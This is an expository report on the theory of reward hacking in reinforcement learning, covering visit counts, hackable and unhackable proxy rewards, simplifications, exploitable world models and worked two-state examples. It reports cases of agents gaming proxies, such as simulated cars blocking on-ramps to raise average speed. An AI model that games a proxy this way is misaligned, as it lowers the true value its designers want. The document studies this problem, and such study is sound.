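# Reward-irrelevant variation in behaviour and the misspecification of objectives

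## Policies, visit counts and behaviour that reward does not distinguish

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program adjusts its behaviour to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The reward represents what the designer wants, and most goals leave part of the agent's behaviour open. For example, a household robot carrying a cup from the kitchen to the sofa can pass a table in its way on the left or the right. Both routes are equally long, and the owner does not care which one it takes.

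That freedom matters because designers seldom write down exactly the reward they mean. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), recall a boat in a racing game that went round in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A designer's room for error depends on what the agent can do and on which of those behaviours the designer values equally. Both need a precise description before anyone can prove anything about them.

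### States, actions and policies

The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$ (where the robot stands, whether it holds the cup) and a set of actions $A$ (step left, step forward, grasp). A transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and an initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The results below assume a finite number of states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, with at least two.

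A reward function $R$ assigns a number $R(s,a)$ to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and they sum to $1/(1-\gamma) = 2$.

A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. Policies defined this way are stationary, because the action probabilities depend only on the current state, not on the time or the past. The return $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards the policy collects.

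Each statement in this theory refers to a policy class, the set of policies under consideration. The class may include every stationary policy, only the deterministic ones, or the policies that a particular training method can produce. Several of the results depend on which class is chosen.

The true reward expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the one the agent optimises. Misspecification is any difference between them that can change how policies rank. A proxy that doubles every true reward is not misspecified, because it doubles every return and keeps the ranking the same.

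### Visit counts and the return

Return looks like a complicated function of a policy. The agent acts, the world responds at random, and the process repeats for ever. A change of variables removes most of the difficulty. For each state and action, add up the discounted probabilities that the policy takes that action in that state at step 0, at step 1, and so on:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

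These are the visit counts of the policy, or its occupancy measure in much of the literature. They form a list of $|S||A|$ numbers, one for each pair of state and action. The return follows from them in two steps. The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum, over all pairs, of the probability of the pair times its reward. Weight by $\gamma^t$, add up over time, and swap the order of the two sums:

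$$J(\pi) = \sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{s,a} P(s_t=s,a_t=a)\,R(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a).$$

So the return is the dot product of the reward vector and the visit counts. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, give the same derivation line by line. They multiply the counts by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. We omit that factor here, so our counts sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

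The formula separates the visit counts, which hold everything about the environment and the agent's conduct, from the reward vector, which holds everything about value. It combines them only in a weighted sum. Each policy becomes a point in a space with $|S||A|$ coordinates, and a reward becomes a direction in that space. In the cup example, the left-hand and right-hand routes are separate points because the robot visits different patches of floor. They have equal return because those patches carry the same reward and the robot reaches them after the same number of steps.

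### How many ways behaviour can vary

Not every list of $|S||A|$ numbers is the visit counts of some policy. An agent cannot keep turning up in a state without having started there or arrived from somewhere, and this gives one conservation equation for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_{a} F(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,F(s,a).$$

The left side is the discounted visits to $s'$. The right side is the probability $\mu(s')$ of starting there plus the discounted inflow from all other visits. Milosevic and Scherf derive the equation by splitting off the first time step, which leaves the same sum shifted by one step and multiplied by $\gamma$. The same system appears in courses on the subject as the constraints of a linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The programme in Cevher's lectures, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has $|S||A|$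 variables, $|S|$ such equations and the requirement that no visit count be negative.

The equations are linearly independent, because keeping only one action per state leaves the square matrix $I - \gamma P^{\top}$, which is invertible whenever $\gamma < 1$. Each equation therefore removes one dimension, leaving $|S||A| - |S| = |S|(|A|-1)$. A policy has the same number of free parameters, since its $|A|$ action probabilities in each of the $|S|$ states must sum to 1, which leaves $|A|-1$ free choices per state.

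The behavioural dimension of a policy class is the number of linearly independent differences between the visit counts of its members. For the class of all stationary policies, it is $|S|(|A|-1)$ if the agent can reach every state. An environment with ten states and four actions then has 40 visit counts and behavioural dimension 30. A small class can have a much lower dimension, because $n$ policies have at most $n-1$ independent differences. For example, if a robot can only choose between two fixed routes round a table, its policy class has dimension one. Skalse and colleagues use a closely related measure, which they interpret as the diversity of behaviour in a class. They count linearly independent visit-count vectors rather than differences, so their figure is always one higher.

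In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) prove that the visit counts of all stationary policies fill a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and that its corners are the visit counts of deterministic policies. Finding the best policy for a reward then means going as far as possible in the direction of that reward without leaving the solid.

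### An example with two states

Skalse and colleagues use an environment small enough to write all of this out on a page. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. Action $a$ always leads to state $a$, from either state. The agent starts in each state with probability one half, and the discount factor is 0.5. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the deterministic policy that takes action $i$ in state 0 and action $j$ in state 1. The visit counts are in the order (s0a0, s0a1, s1a0, s1a1), where s0a1 stands for action 1 in state 0.

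The policy $\pi_{00}$ always heads for state 0. If the agent starts there, it stays there, and s0a0 gets the whole weight of 2. If it starts in state 1, it takes action 0 there once, for a weight of 1, and then spends the remaining weight of 1 in state 0. Averaging the two cases gives 1.5 for s0a0 and 0.5 for s1a0. The same calculation gives the visit counts for the other three policies. The last column gives the return for the reward (0, 3, 2, 1).

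| Policy | What the agent does | Visit counts | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| π00 | goes to state 0 and stays | (1.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | 1 |
| π01 | stays where it started | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| π10 | switches state at every step | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 5 |
| π11 | goes to state 1 and stays | (0, 0.5, 0, 1.5) | 3 |

The return of $\pi_{10}$, for instance, is 3 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 5.

By the formula the behavioural dimension should be 2 × (2 − 1) = 2, and the table bears this out. Subtract the counts of $\pi_{00}$ from those of the other three policies:

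- $\pi_{01} - \pi_{00}$ = (−0.5, 0, −0.5, 1)
- $\pi_{10} - \pi_{00}$ = (−1.5, 1, 0.5, 0)
- $\pi_{11} - \pi_{00}$ = (−1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5)

The third line equals 1.5 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, so only two of the differences are independent. This also follows from the conservation equations, which here reduce to s0a0 + 2·s0a1 − s1a0 = 1 and 2·s1a0 + s1a1 − s0a1 = 1. Every row of the table satisfies both. Given the counts for s0a1 and s1a1, the equations determine the other two.

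Every stationary policy can therefore be plotted in two dimensions, with the count for s0a1 on the horizontal axis and the count for s1a1 on the vertical axis. The deterministic policies are at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1.5), and the randomising policies fill the quadrilateral between them. For the reward (0, 3, 2, 1), the return is 1 + 4 × s0a1, so it rises from left to right and is constant along any vertical line.

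The example also shows that return is linear in the visit counts but not in the action probabilities. An agent that tosses a coin once and then follows either $\pi_{00}$ or $\pi_{11}$ for good has the average of the two policies' visit counts and a return of 2. An agent that instead tosses a coin to choose each action has visit counts of 0.5 throughout and a return of 3.

### Reward-irrelevant variation

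In the table, $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ have different visit counts but the same return. Two such policies tie if the return is calculated from the true reward. This report calls the differences in visit counts between tied policies reward-irrelevant variation. The phrase is only descriptive, and the formal idea comes from Skalse and colleagues, who group policies by return and then count the independent directions in which visit counts vary within the groups.

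Ties in return are normal when the class of policies is rich. If a reward distinguishes between any stationary policies, the return varies along only one direction in the space of behaviour and is constant along the others. With ten states and four actions, that leaves 29 independent directions in which the agent could change its behaviour, at least slightly, without affecting its return.

Such differences arise for two reasons. Some involve features that carry no value. Skalse and colleagues mention an obstacle that can be passed in several ways, where the choice of route changes the visit counts but not the reward. The table between the kitchen and the sofa is an obstacle of this kind. If the owner doubled or halved the value of a delivered cup, passing the table on the left would still earn the same reward as passing it on the right.

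Other ties are trade-offs between valued things that happen to balance. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the owner. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom is then worth the same as cleaning the kitchen alone. The owner cares about every room, and the tie would disappear if the kitchen were worth 3.1.

The tie in the two-state example is also a balanced trade-off. $\pi_{00}$ gets its return from half a visit to s1a0, which has a reward of 2 per visit, while $\pi_{01}$ gets the same return from one visit to s1a1, which has a reward of 1. The tie depends on the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, $\pi_{00}$ still has a return of 1, but $\pi_{01}$ has a return of 5.

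Two policies can have equal dot products because they differ only in features with no value, or because their differences in valued features cancel out. The distinction matters to someone designing a proxy. Ignoring which side of the table the robot takes leaves out nothing that anyone wanted, but if the proxy treats the attic and the bedroom as interchangeable with the kitchen, the designer has to get the relative worth of the three rooms exactly right.

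### Comparing a proxy with the true reward

Four terms from Skalse and colleagues describe how two rewards can relate. All four are relative to an environment and a policy class.

A reward is trivial if every policy in the class has the same return. A constant reward is the obvious case, but a reward that varies can also be trivial. In the two-state environment, the reward (0, −1, 2, 1) gives each of the four policies, and every random one, a return of exactly 1, because its entries are the coefficients of the second conservation equation, which every policy must satisfy.

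Two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the class identically. Subtracting that trivial reward from (0, 3, 2, 1) gives (0, 4, 0, 0), which lowers the returns from 1, 1, 5 and 3 to 0, 0, 4 and 2 without changing their order. Karwowski and colleagues give a general test for the class of all policies. They remove from each reward vector the part orthogonal to every possible difference in visit counts, and two non-trivial rewards are equivalent exactly when the remainders point in the same direction. In the example, only s0a1 has any value under (0, 4, 0, 0), and neither $\pi_{00}$ nor $\pi_{01}$ ever visits it, so their tie now comes from features without value. Whether a tie counts as a balanced trade-off thus depends on how the designer writes the reward, even where the ranking is the same. The choice between equivalent rewards also matters once the environment changes, because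 at a discount factor of 0.9 the tie holds under (0, 4, 0, 0) but breaks under (0, 3, 2, 1).

Two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies ranks strictly one way under the first and strictly the other way under the second. If the owner of the cleaning robot values all three rooms at 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms with a higher proxy return is worse for the owner. Whether rounding makes a proxy hackable is just as hard to predict. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values each at 1 is unhackable, but it becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other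 two rooms together.

This standard is strict. One reversed pair is enough to fail it, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to encounter it. The definition is also symmetric between proxy and true reward. Skalse and colleagues defend the strictness because nobody can predict well which policies a training run will pass through, but they concede that the definition is arguably too strict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the same test from rewards to an agent that plans with a wrong model of its environment, and also repairs a gap in one of the original theorems.

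A simplification is a proxy that keeps every tie of the true reward, reverses no preference and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. Let the true reward in the two-state environment be (0, 3, 2, 2), with returns of 1, 2, 5 and 4.5 in the order of the table. The proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) gives returns of 1, 1, 5 and 3. It ties $\pi_{00}$ with $\pi_{01}$ and keeps the rest of the order, so it is a simplification among the four deterministic policies. Existing ties in a true reward can rule out a simplification. The unhackable proxy for the cleaning robot is not a simplification, because the owner values the attic and the kitchen equally and the proxy assigns them different values.

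The example fails if the agent can randomise. A policy that always takes action 0 in state 1, and takes action 1 in state 0 about 7% of the time, has a return of 1.4 under both rewards. Moving from $\pi_{01}$ to this policy raises the proxy return from 1 to 1.4 but lowers the true return from 2 to 1.4. The failure does not depend on these particular numbers, as Skalse and colleagues proved for every environment of this kind.

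## Why no imperfect proxy is fully safe when policies can vary continuously

The proxy in the last example failed once the agent could adjust its action probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any policy class that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. Two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on such a class must be equivalent on it. So if the true reward is non-trivial, a proxy either ranks every pair of policies correctly, ranks all policies as equal, or reverses at least one preference.

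In general, one ranking can leave out distinctions that another makes without ever reversing them. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a later summary of the theorem, compares the functions tanh and ReLU. Tanh rises everywhere, while ReLU is zero for all negative numbers and rises only after that, so the two never put a pair of numbers in opposite orders. A reward that behaved like ReLU could leave out details and still be a safe proxy. But return is a weighted sum of visit counts, and a weighted sum cannot be flat in one region and rise in another.

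Skalse and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along a line. Suppose the true reward is 1 at point A, 0.3 at a nearby point B and 0.05 at a distant point C. The proxy rounds these to 1, 1 and 0. An agent at B can stay there, or toss a coin and settle at A or C. Once the agent has settled, the coin toss averages 0.525 per step under the true reward, compared with 0.3 for staying. Under the proxy, it averages 0.5, compared with 1 for staying. The rounding keeps the three points in order but reverses the preference between the two policies.

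### Mixing the best and the worst policy

The proof is shortest for an agent with a memory, which can choose between policies at random at the start and keep following the one it chose. Suppose two non-trivial rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy $\pi^\star$ is best under both. Among the policies with the highest $R_1$ return, let $\pi^\star$ be one with the highest $R_2$ return. Any policy with a higher $R_2$ return would have a lower $R_1$ return, so the two rewards would rank it and $\pi^\star$ in opposite orders. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst under both.

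Let $\pi_\lambda$ follow $\pi^\star$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_\perp$ otherwise. As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, both returns rise linearly from worst to best. Any policy $\pi$ therefore has the same $R_1$ return as exactly one mixture, $\pi_\alpha$, and the same $R_2$ return as exactly one mixture, $\pi_\beta$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the mixture halfway between them has a higher $R_1$ return than $\pi$ but a lower $R_2$ return, which is a reversal. If $\alpha > \beta$, the halfway mixture has a lower $R_1$ return and a higher $R_2$ return, which is also a reversal. So if there are no reversals, $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

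In the two-state environment, under both the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) and the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1), $\pi_{10}$ has the highest return, 5, and no policy has a return below that of $\pi_{00}$, which is 1. The policy $\pi_{01}$ has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. A mixture that puts weight $\lambda = 1/8$ on $\pi_{10}$ and the rest on $\pi_{00}$ has a return of 1.5 under both rewards. The proxy therefore ranks this mixture above $\pi_{01}$, even though its true return is lower.

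Skalse and colleagues do not apply this argument to stationary policies, because an agent that tosses a coin once and remembers the result is not following a stationary policy. The argument still works for the class of all stationary policies, because their visit counts form a convex set. Some stationary policy therefore has exactly the same visit counts as the mixture, and hence the same returns. A smaller class may not contain that policy, so the general theorem needs a different proof.

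### The proof for smaller classes

Let $n = |S|(|A|-1)$ be the behavioural dimension of the class of all stationary policies. Every policy in an open set gives each action a positive probability, so it visits every state. Dividing its count for an action in a state by its total count for that state then gives the action's probability. Policies in the open set therefore correspond one to one with their visit counts, and both have $n$ dimensions. So there is a small ball of visit counts in which every point is achieved by some policy in the class.

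1. Take any tie of the true reward, between two policies anywhere in the class with visit counts $f$ and $f'$. Let $g$ be the centre of the ball, and shrink the tie towards it by setting $\tilde f = g + c(f-g)$ and $\tilde f' = g + c(f'-g)$. For small enough $c$ both points lie inside the ball. They differ by $c(f-f')$, so they also have equal true return.
2. The points with the same true return as $\tilde f$ form a hyperplane, a flat surface with $n-1$ dimensions. The points with the same proxy return form another. If the two hyperplanes differ, they cross at $\tilde f$ and cut the ball into wedges, and in one wedge the true return is higher than at $\tilde f$ while the proxy return is lower. The class contains policies with those visit counts, so the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore share a hyperplane.
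3. The point $\tilde f'$ lies on the shared hyperplane, so it has the same proxy return as $\tilde f$. The difference $f-f'$ is a multiple of $\tilde f-\tilde f'$, so the two original policies tie under the proxy as well.

The same argument with the two rewards swapped shows that any policies tied under the proxy are also tied under the true reward. Since the two rewards have the same ties and never order two policies in opposite ways, they give the same ranking.

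The plot of the two-state environment shows such a crossing. The horizontal axis is the s0a1 count $x$, and the vertical axis is the s1a1 count $y$. Lines of equal proxy return are vertical. The true return is $1 + 4x + y$, so lines of equal true return slope steeply down to the right and cross the vertical ones at every point. The policy that chooses every action at random is at (0.5, 0.5). Moving from there to (0.51, 0.45) raises the proxy return by 0.04 and lowers the true return by 0.01.

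### Why ties leave so little room

The true return varies along only one direction of behaviour, so the policies that tie with a given policy fill $n-1$ of the $n$ dimensions. A proxy that respects all these ties must be constant along $n-1$ independent directions, so it can vary along only one. Apart from its scale, the proxy then has three options: it can increase along that direction, which makes it equivalent to the true reward; decrease, which reverses every preference; or stay constant, which makes it trivial.

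A simplification has to respect ties by definition, so this count already rules out every non-trivial simplification. An unhackable proxy is allowed to break ties, but when policies vary continuously, breaking a tie leads to a reversal. This is because any bonus for a difference the owner does not care about, however small, outweighs a small enough loss of something the owner does care about. Suppose the owner of the cup-carrying robot values a delivered cup at 1 and does not care which side of the table the robot passes, while the proxy adds 0.01 for passing on the left. A robot that goes left and delivers the cup 99.5% of the time has a proxy return of 1.005, while a robot that goes right and always delivers has a proxy return of 1. The proxy ranks the first robot higher, but the owner prefers the second.

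Reward-irrelevant variation makes misspecification harder to avoid because each additional way to vary behaviour without changing the true reward is another direction in which the proxy must have exactly zero slope.

Designers have some freedom in how they write a reward, but they cannot omit anything that affects how it ranks policies. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) lists the changes that preserve this ranking. A designer can multiply the reward by a positive number or apply potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. These additions cancel along any path, apart from a constant set by the starting state. For example, the rewards (0, 3, 2, 1) and (0, 4, 0, 0) from the two-state environment differ by potential shaping with $\Phi(0)=0$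 and $\Phi(1)=-2$. A designer can also shift reward between the possible next states of an action, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same.

### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies on the grounds that training will not produce them. Skalse and colleagues consider two restricted classes: policies whose return is within some fixed margin of the best, and policies that take one favoured action in each state with at least some fixed probability below 1, such as 99%. The theorem covers both because each class contains an open set. A small change in action probabilities changes the return only slightly, so every policy close enough to a slightly randomised version of the best policy is also near-optimal. In the second class, a policy that takes its favoured action 99.5% of the time stays above 99% after any small enough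 change.

In the two-state environment, the policies at points (0.98, 0.05) and (0.985, 0.01) both have returns within 0.1 of the maximum of 5 under both the proxy and the true reward. Moving from the first point to the second raises the proxy return from 4.92 to 4.94 but lowers the true return from 4.97 to 4.95.

The loss here is small, as it must be when every policy in the class is near-optimal under the true reward, because the true returns of any two such policies differ by at most the margin of near-optimality. However, a designer who could select policies that way would not need a proxy, and near-optimality under the proxy does not limit differences in true return in the same way.

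### A proof from gradients

Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove the theorem another way in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. They work directly with action probabilities and treat each return as a function of them. This function is a ratio of two polynomials, so it has a gradient, the direction in which the return rises fastest. At any policy where both gradients are non-zero, they can relate in three ways:

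- If they are linearly independent, some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Finding it means solving two linear equations in at least two unknowns.
- If they point in opposite directions, following either gradient raises one return and lowers the other.
- If they point in the same direction, no small step separates the two returns to first order.

In the first two cases, a small step from the policy along the chosen direction and an equal step from it in the opposite direction give two policies that the two returns rank in opposite orders. Such a reversal can therefore be avoided only if the gradients are aligned throughout the open set.

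The harder part of the proof shows that if the gradients are aligned in this way, $R_1$ and $R_2$ must be equivalent. If an equation between two ratios of polynomials holds on a small region, it holds wherever both are defined, so the alignment extends to all policies that give every action a positive probability. Any two of these policies with equal $R_1$ return are joined by a path of such policies along which that return stays constant. Because the gradients are aligned, the $R_2$ return also stays constant along the path. One return is therefore an increasing function of the other, and by continuity this also holds for policies that never take some actions.

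The gradient argument also applies to neural networks, which the theorem often does not cover. In a task with camera images as input, a network typically has far fewer parameters than the environment has states, so the set of policies it can produce contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues leave such infinite classes partly unresolved and show that some allow simplifications. But the argument's small step forwards and backwards can be taken in network parameters as well as in action probabilities. If the two gradients with respect to the parameters are independent or opposed at any one setting, the network can produce a reversed pair.

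### Errors in a model of the environment

Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed the new proof because they were studying agents that plan with a learned model of the environment. The model's transition probabilities may be wrong even if the reward is right. They call two transition models exploitable if the models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as hackable rewards do. The hyperplane proof does not carry over, because a policy has different visit counts under each model, so the two returns are no longer weighted sums of the same numbers. The gradient proof does not rely on that property, and it shows that any two non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models are exploitable on every policy class that contains an open set, including the near-optimal and the nearly deterministic policies.

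The authors then relax the definition. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies differs in return by more than $\varepsilon$ under each model, in opposite directions. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the models' next-state probabilities for any state and action. A value of 0.01 means that at most 1% of the probability goes to the wrong next states. No pair is $\varepsilon$-exploitable as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

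$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the square root is $\sqrt{400} = 20$ and the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.91. The paper also gives a rougher rule, $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$, which comes to 10. Extending the safe horizon to 100 steps at the same tolerance would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0001.

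The formula rests on a bound that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived for the return of one policy under two models. They track how much the two predicted distributions over states overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the overlap, so at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Rewards on the overlapping part are equal, and the rest can contribute a difference of at most 1 per step. Summing with discounting gives a maximum error of

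$$B = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

With a horizon of 11 and $\delta = 0.01$, this is 11 − 10 = 1. Suppose two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ under each model, in opposite directions. The two differences add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, and their total also equals the sum of two errors of at most $B$ each, so $B$ must exceed $\varepsilon$. Keeping $B$ at or below $\varepsilon$ therefore rules out such pairs.

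The bound cannot be improved in general. Bhamidipaty and colleagues construct an environment with two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives no reward and has no exit. In the rewarding state, one action keeps the agent there, and the other moves it to the state with no reward with probability $\delta$ at each step. The second model swaps the effects of the two actions. At a horizon of 11 and $\delta = 0.01$, the safe action has a value of 11 and the risky one 10, but the action that is safe in one model is risky in the other.

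Typical pairs may do much better. The paper also compares models of a three-state environment with a discount factor of 0.9, for policies with a single adjustable parameter. For one pair with $\delta = 0.64$, the largest reversal was 4.35, against a guarantee of 8.52. For another pair with a larger $\delta$ (0.81), it was 0.66, against a guarantee of 8.79. In these cases, the size of a model's error was a poor guide to the size of the largest reversal.

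Reward errors can be added up in the same way. If a proxy never differs from the true reward by more than $c$ in any state and action, returns differ by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, so the two rewards cannot rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by more than that amount. With $c = 0.01$ and a tolerance of 1, the horizon can be 100 steps instead of 11. A wrong reward affects the return only when the agent collects it, while a wrong transition can put the agent in the wrong state for the rest of its run. This bound assumes that the error is small everywhere, but *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) finds that in many realistic cases the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

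### A hackable proxy may still do no harm

The two-state proxy has fairly large reversals. The policy $\pi_{11}$ has a true return of 4.5 and a proxy return of 3. A policy that always takes action 0 in state 1, and takes action 1 in state 0 about 41% of the time, has a return of 3.04 under both. Switching from $\pi_{11}$ to this policy raises the proxy return by 0.04 and lowers the true return by 1.46, on a scale from 1 to 5. Yet an agent that fully maximises the proxy ends up at $\pi_{10}$, which is also the best policy under the true reward. Whether the proxy does any damage therefore depends on which policies training passes through and where it stops, and the definition of hackability doesn't take these into account.

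The definition also ignores the order in which an agent finds the two policies in a reversed pair. Training tends to raise the proxy return, so the pair is dangerous mainly if the agent finds the truly better policy first. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. It therefore hardly matters that a dishwashing reward would rank solving climate change below clean plates. They are more worried about simple behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return. An agent could find it early in training, which would lead the designer to trust the proxy before further optimisation drives the true return down.

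Skalse and colleagues suggest two less strict definitions. One would ignore pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some threshold, and the other would weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. The second needs assumptions about which policies an optimiser visits, and they leave it to future work. They answer the objection that their own definition is too strict by saying that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

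The theorem therefore implies that, on a rich policy class, nobody can show that raising the proxy return will never lower the true return, unless the proxy already ranks every policy correctly. This applies to a narrow task reward as much as to a careless one, because a reward for clean dishes does not rank policies as the owner's wider values do. Skalse and colleagues go further and write that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The first half of that claim is well supported, but the second does not follow, because the theorem gives neither the size nor the probability of a fall in true return. Their practical advice, to train with a learned reward in a controlled setting and validate the resulting policy before deployment, does not depend on that second half.

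Laidlaw and colleagues call the original definition "clearly too restrictive" and replace it with one based on a reference policy, such as typical human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that maximises it can have a lower true return than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, average speed correlates with short commutes under ordinary driving. Autonomous cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps so that the motorway flowed freely, and the true return fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this less strict definition.

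The two tests give different results for the two-state proxy. With random action choice as the reference policy, the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.92, and its best policy is also best under the true reward, so Laidlaw and colleagues would count it as unhackable. Their test is closer to what designers usually fear, but a proxy can pass it even if its best policy only just beats the reference policy and falls far short of what the agent could have achieved. The test also doesn't assess the policies that training goes through before it reaches the maximum.

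## How ties between policies restrict simpler rewards

The theorem about continuously varying policies does not cover an agent that can follow only finitely many policies. A robot that never randomises is such an agent, because a finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies. A designer who picks the best of twenty trained controllers also chooses from a finite class. Skalse and colleagues state that on any such class, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. This is correct with one exception, which they missed. However, some true rewards have no simplification, and whether one exists depends on how the reward's ties between policies are arranged.

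### Rotating a reward until two policies tie

The plot of the two-state environment shows the s0a1 count $x$ on the horizontal axis and the s1a1 count $y$ on the vertical axis. The return of every non-trivial reward rises fastest in one direction. The true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) has return $1 + 4x + y$, which rises fastest in the direction (4, 1), about 14° above the horizontal. This reward ranks the deterministic policies $\pi_{00} < \pi_{01} < \pi_{11} < \pi_{10}$.

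As the direction turns clockwise from the true reward, the ranking stays the same until the direction is horizontal, which is the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). There $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ tie, and turning any further reverses them. Returns change continuously as the direction turns, so a strict preference has to become a tie before it can reverse, and a designer who stops at the first tie reverses no preferences. Turning anticlockwise from the true reward instead leads to a tie between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{10}$ at about 18°, in the direction (3, 1). Every direction between these two edges gives the same ranking as the true reward, and each edge is a simplification of it.

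The general proof uses the same idea. Skalse and colleagues follow a continuous path from the true reward to its negative that never passes through a trivial reward. The negative reverses every preference, so some strict preference must become a tie along the way. The reward at the first point where this happens is the proxy they need. The path may also break ties in the true reward, but breaking a tie does not make two rewards hackable.

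The picture also explains why rewards in this environment produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies, a count found by computer search in the same paper. The four policies form six pairs, and each pair ties along one line of directions. These six distinct lines cut the circle of directions into 12 wedges, one for each ranking that rewards can produce. Each wedge has two edges, so each of these rankings has two non-trivial simplifications.

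Geometers have studied such rankings since the nineteenth century. *Sweeps, polytopes, oriented matroids, and allowable graphs of permutations* (Padrol and Philippe, 2021) treats them in any number of dimensions, by sweeping a flat surface across a set of points and listing the points in the order the surface meets them. For each pair of points, the directions that make them tie form a hyperplane. These hyperplanes divide the space of directions into cones. All directions inside a cone give the same ranking, and the faces of the cone give coarser rankings, in which some neighbours are tied. Simplifying a reward therefore means moving to a smaller face of its cone. A reward on an edge of the cone has no non-trivial simplification, because the only smaller face is the zero reward.

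The cones get narrower as the class of policies grows. For example, 100 policies in a plane form 4,950 pairs. If no two pairs tie in the same direction, the average cone is only about 0.04° wide, so a typical reward can change only slightly before it reaches a tie. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* concludes that the result for finite classes is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because it essentially relies on small perturbations of the true reward. That is fair for a large class with no particular structure, but when the policies have more structure, as they do for the cleaning robot below, a safe proxy can differ a great deal from the true reward.

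### Policies that lie on one line

The original theorem requires only two policies with different visit counts, which is not enough to guarantee an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor trivial. Suppose the class contains just policies A and B, and the true reward ranks A higher. A proxy must then rank A higher, which makes it equivalent, rank B higher, which makes it hackable, or tie them, which makes it trivial.

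A set of three policies can also lack a non-trivial simplification. In the two-state environment, three policies all take action 0 in state 1, but in state 0 the first never takes action 1, the second takes it 40% of the time and the third always takes it. They lie at (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) in the plot. Because these points are on a line, any reward either ranks the policies in order along it, in one direction or the other, or ties all three. As the reward vector rotates, all three pairwise preferences become ties at once, so the first proxy with a new tie is trivial.

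*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Some three policies then have visit counts that differ in two independent directions. A trivial reward must be orthogonal to both, so the trivial rewards occupy at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards. A path can go round an obstacle that thin, just as a person can walk round a pole in a room but not through a wall that divides it. The paper calls the correction minor and the condition easy to satisfy in practice, but having many policies does not guarantee it, since their visit counts could all lie on a line such as the one above.

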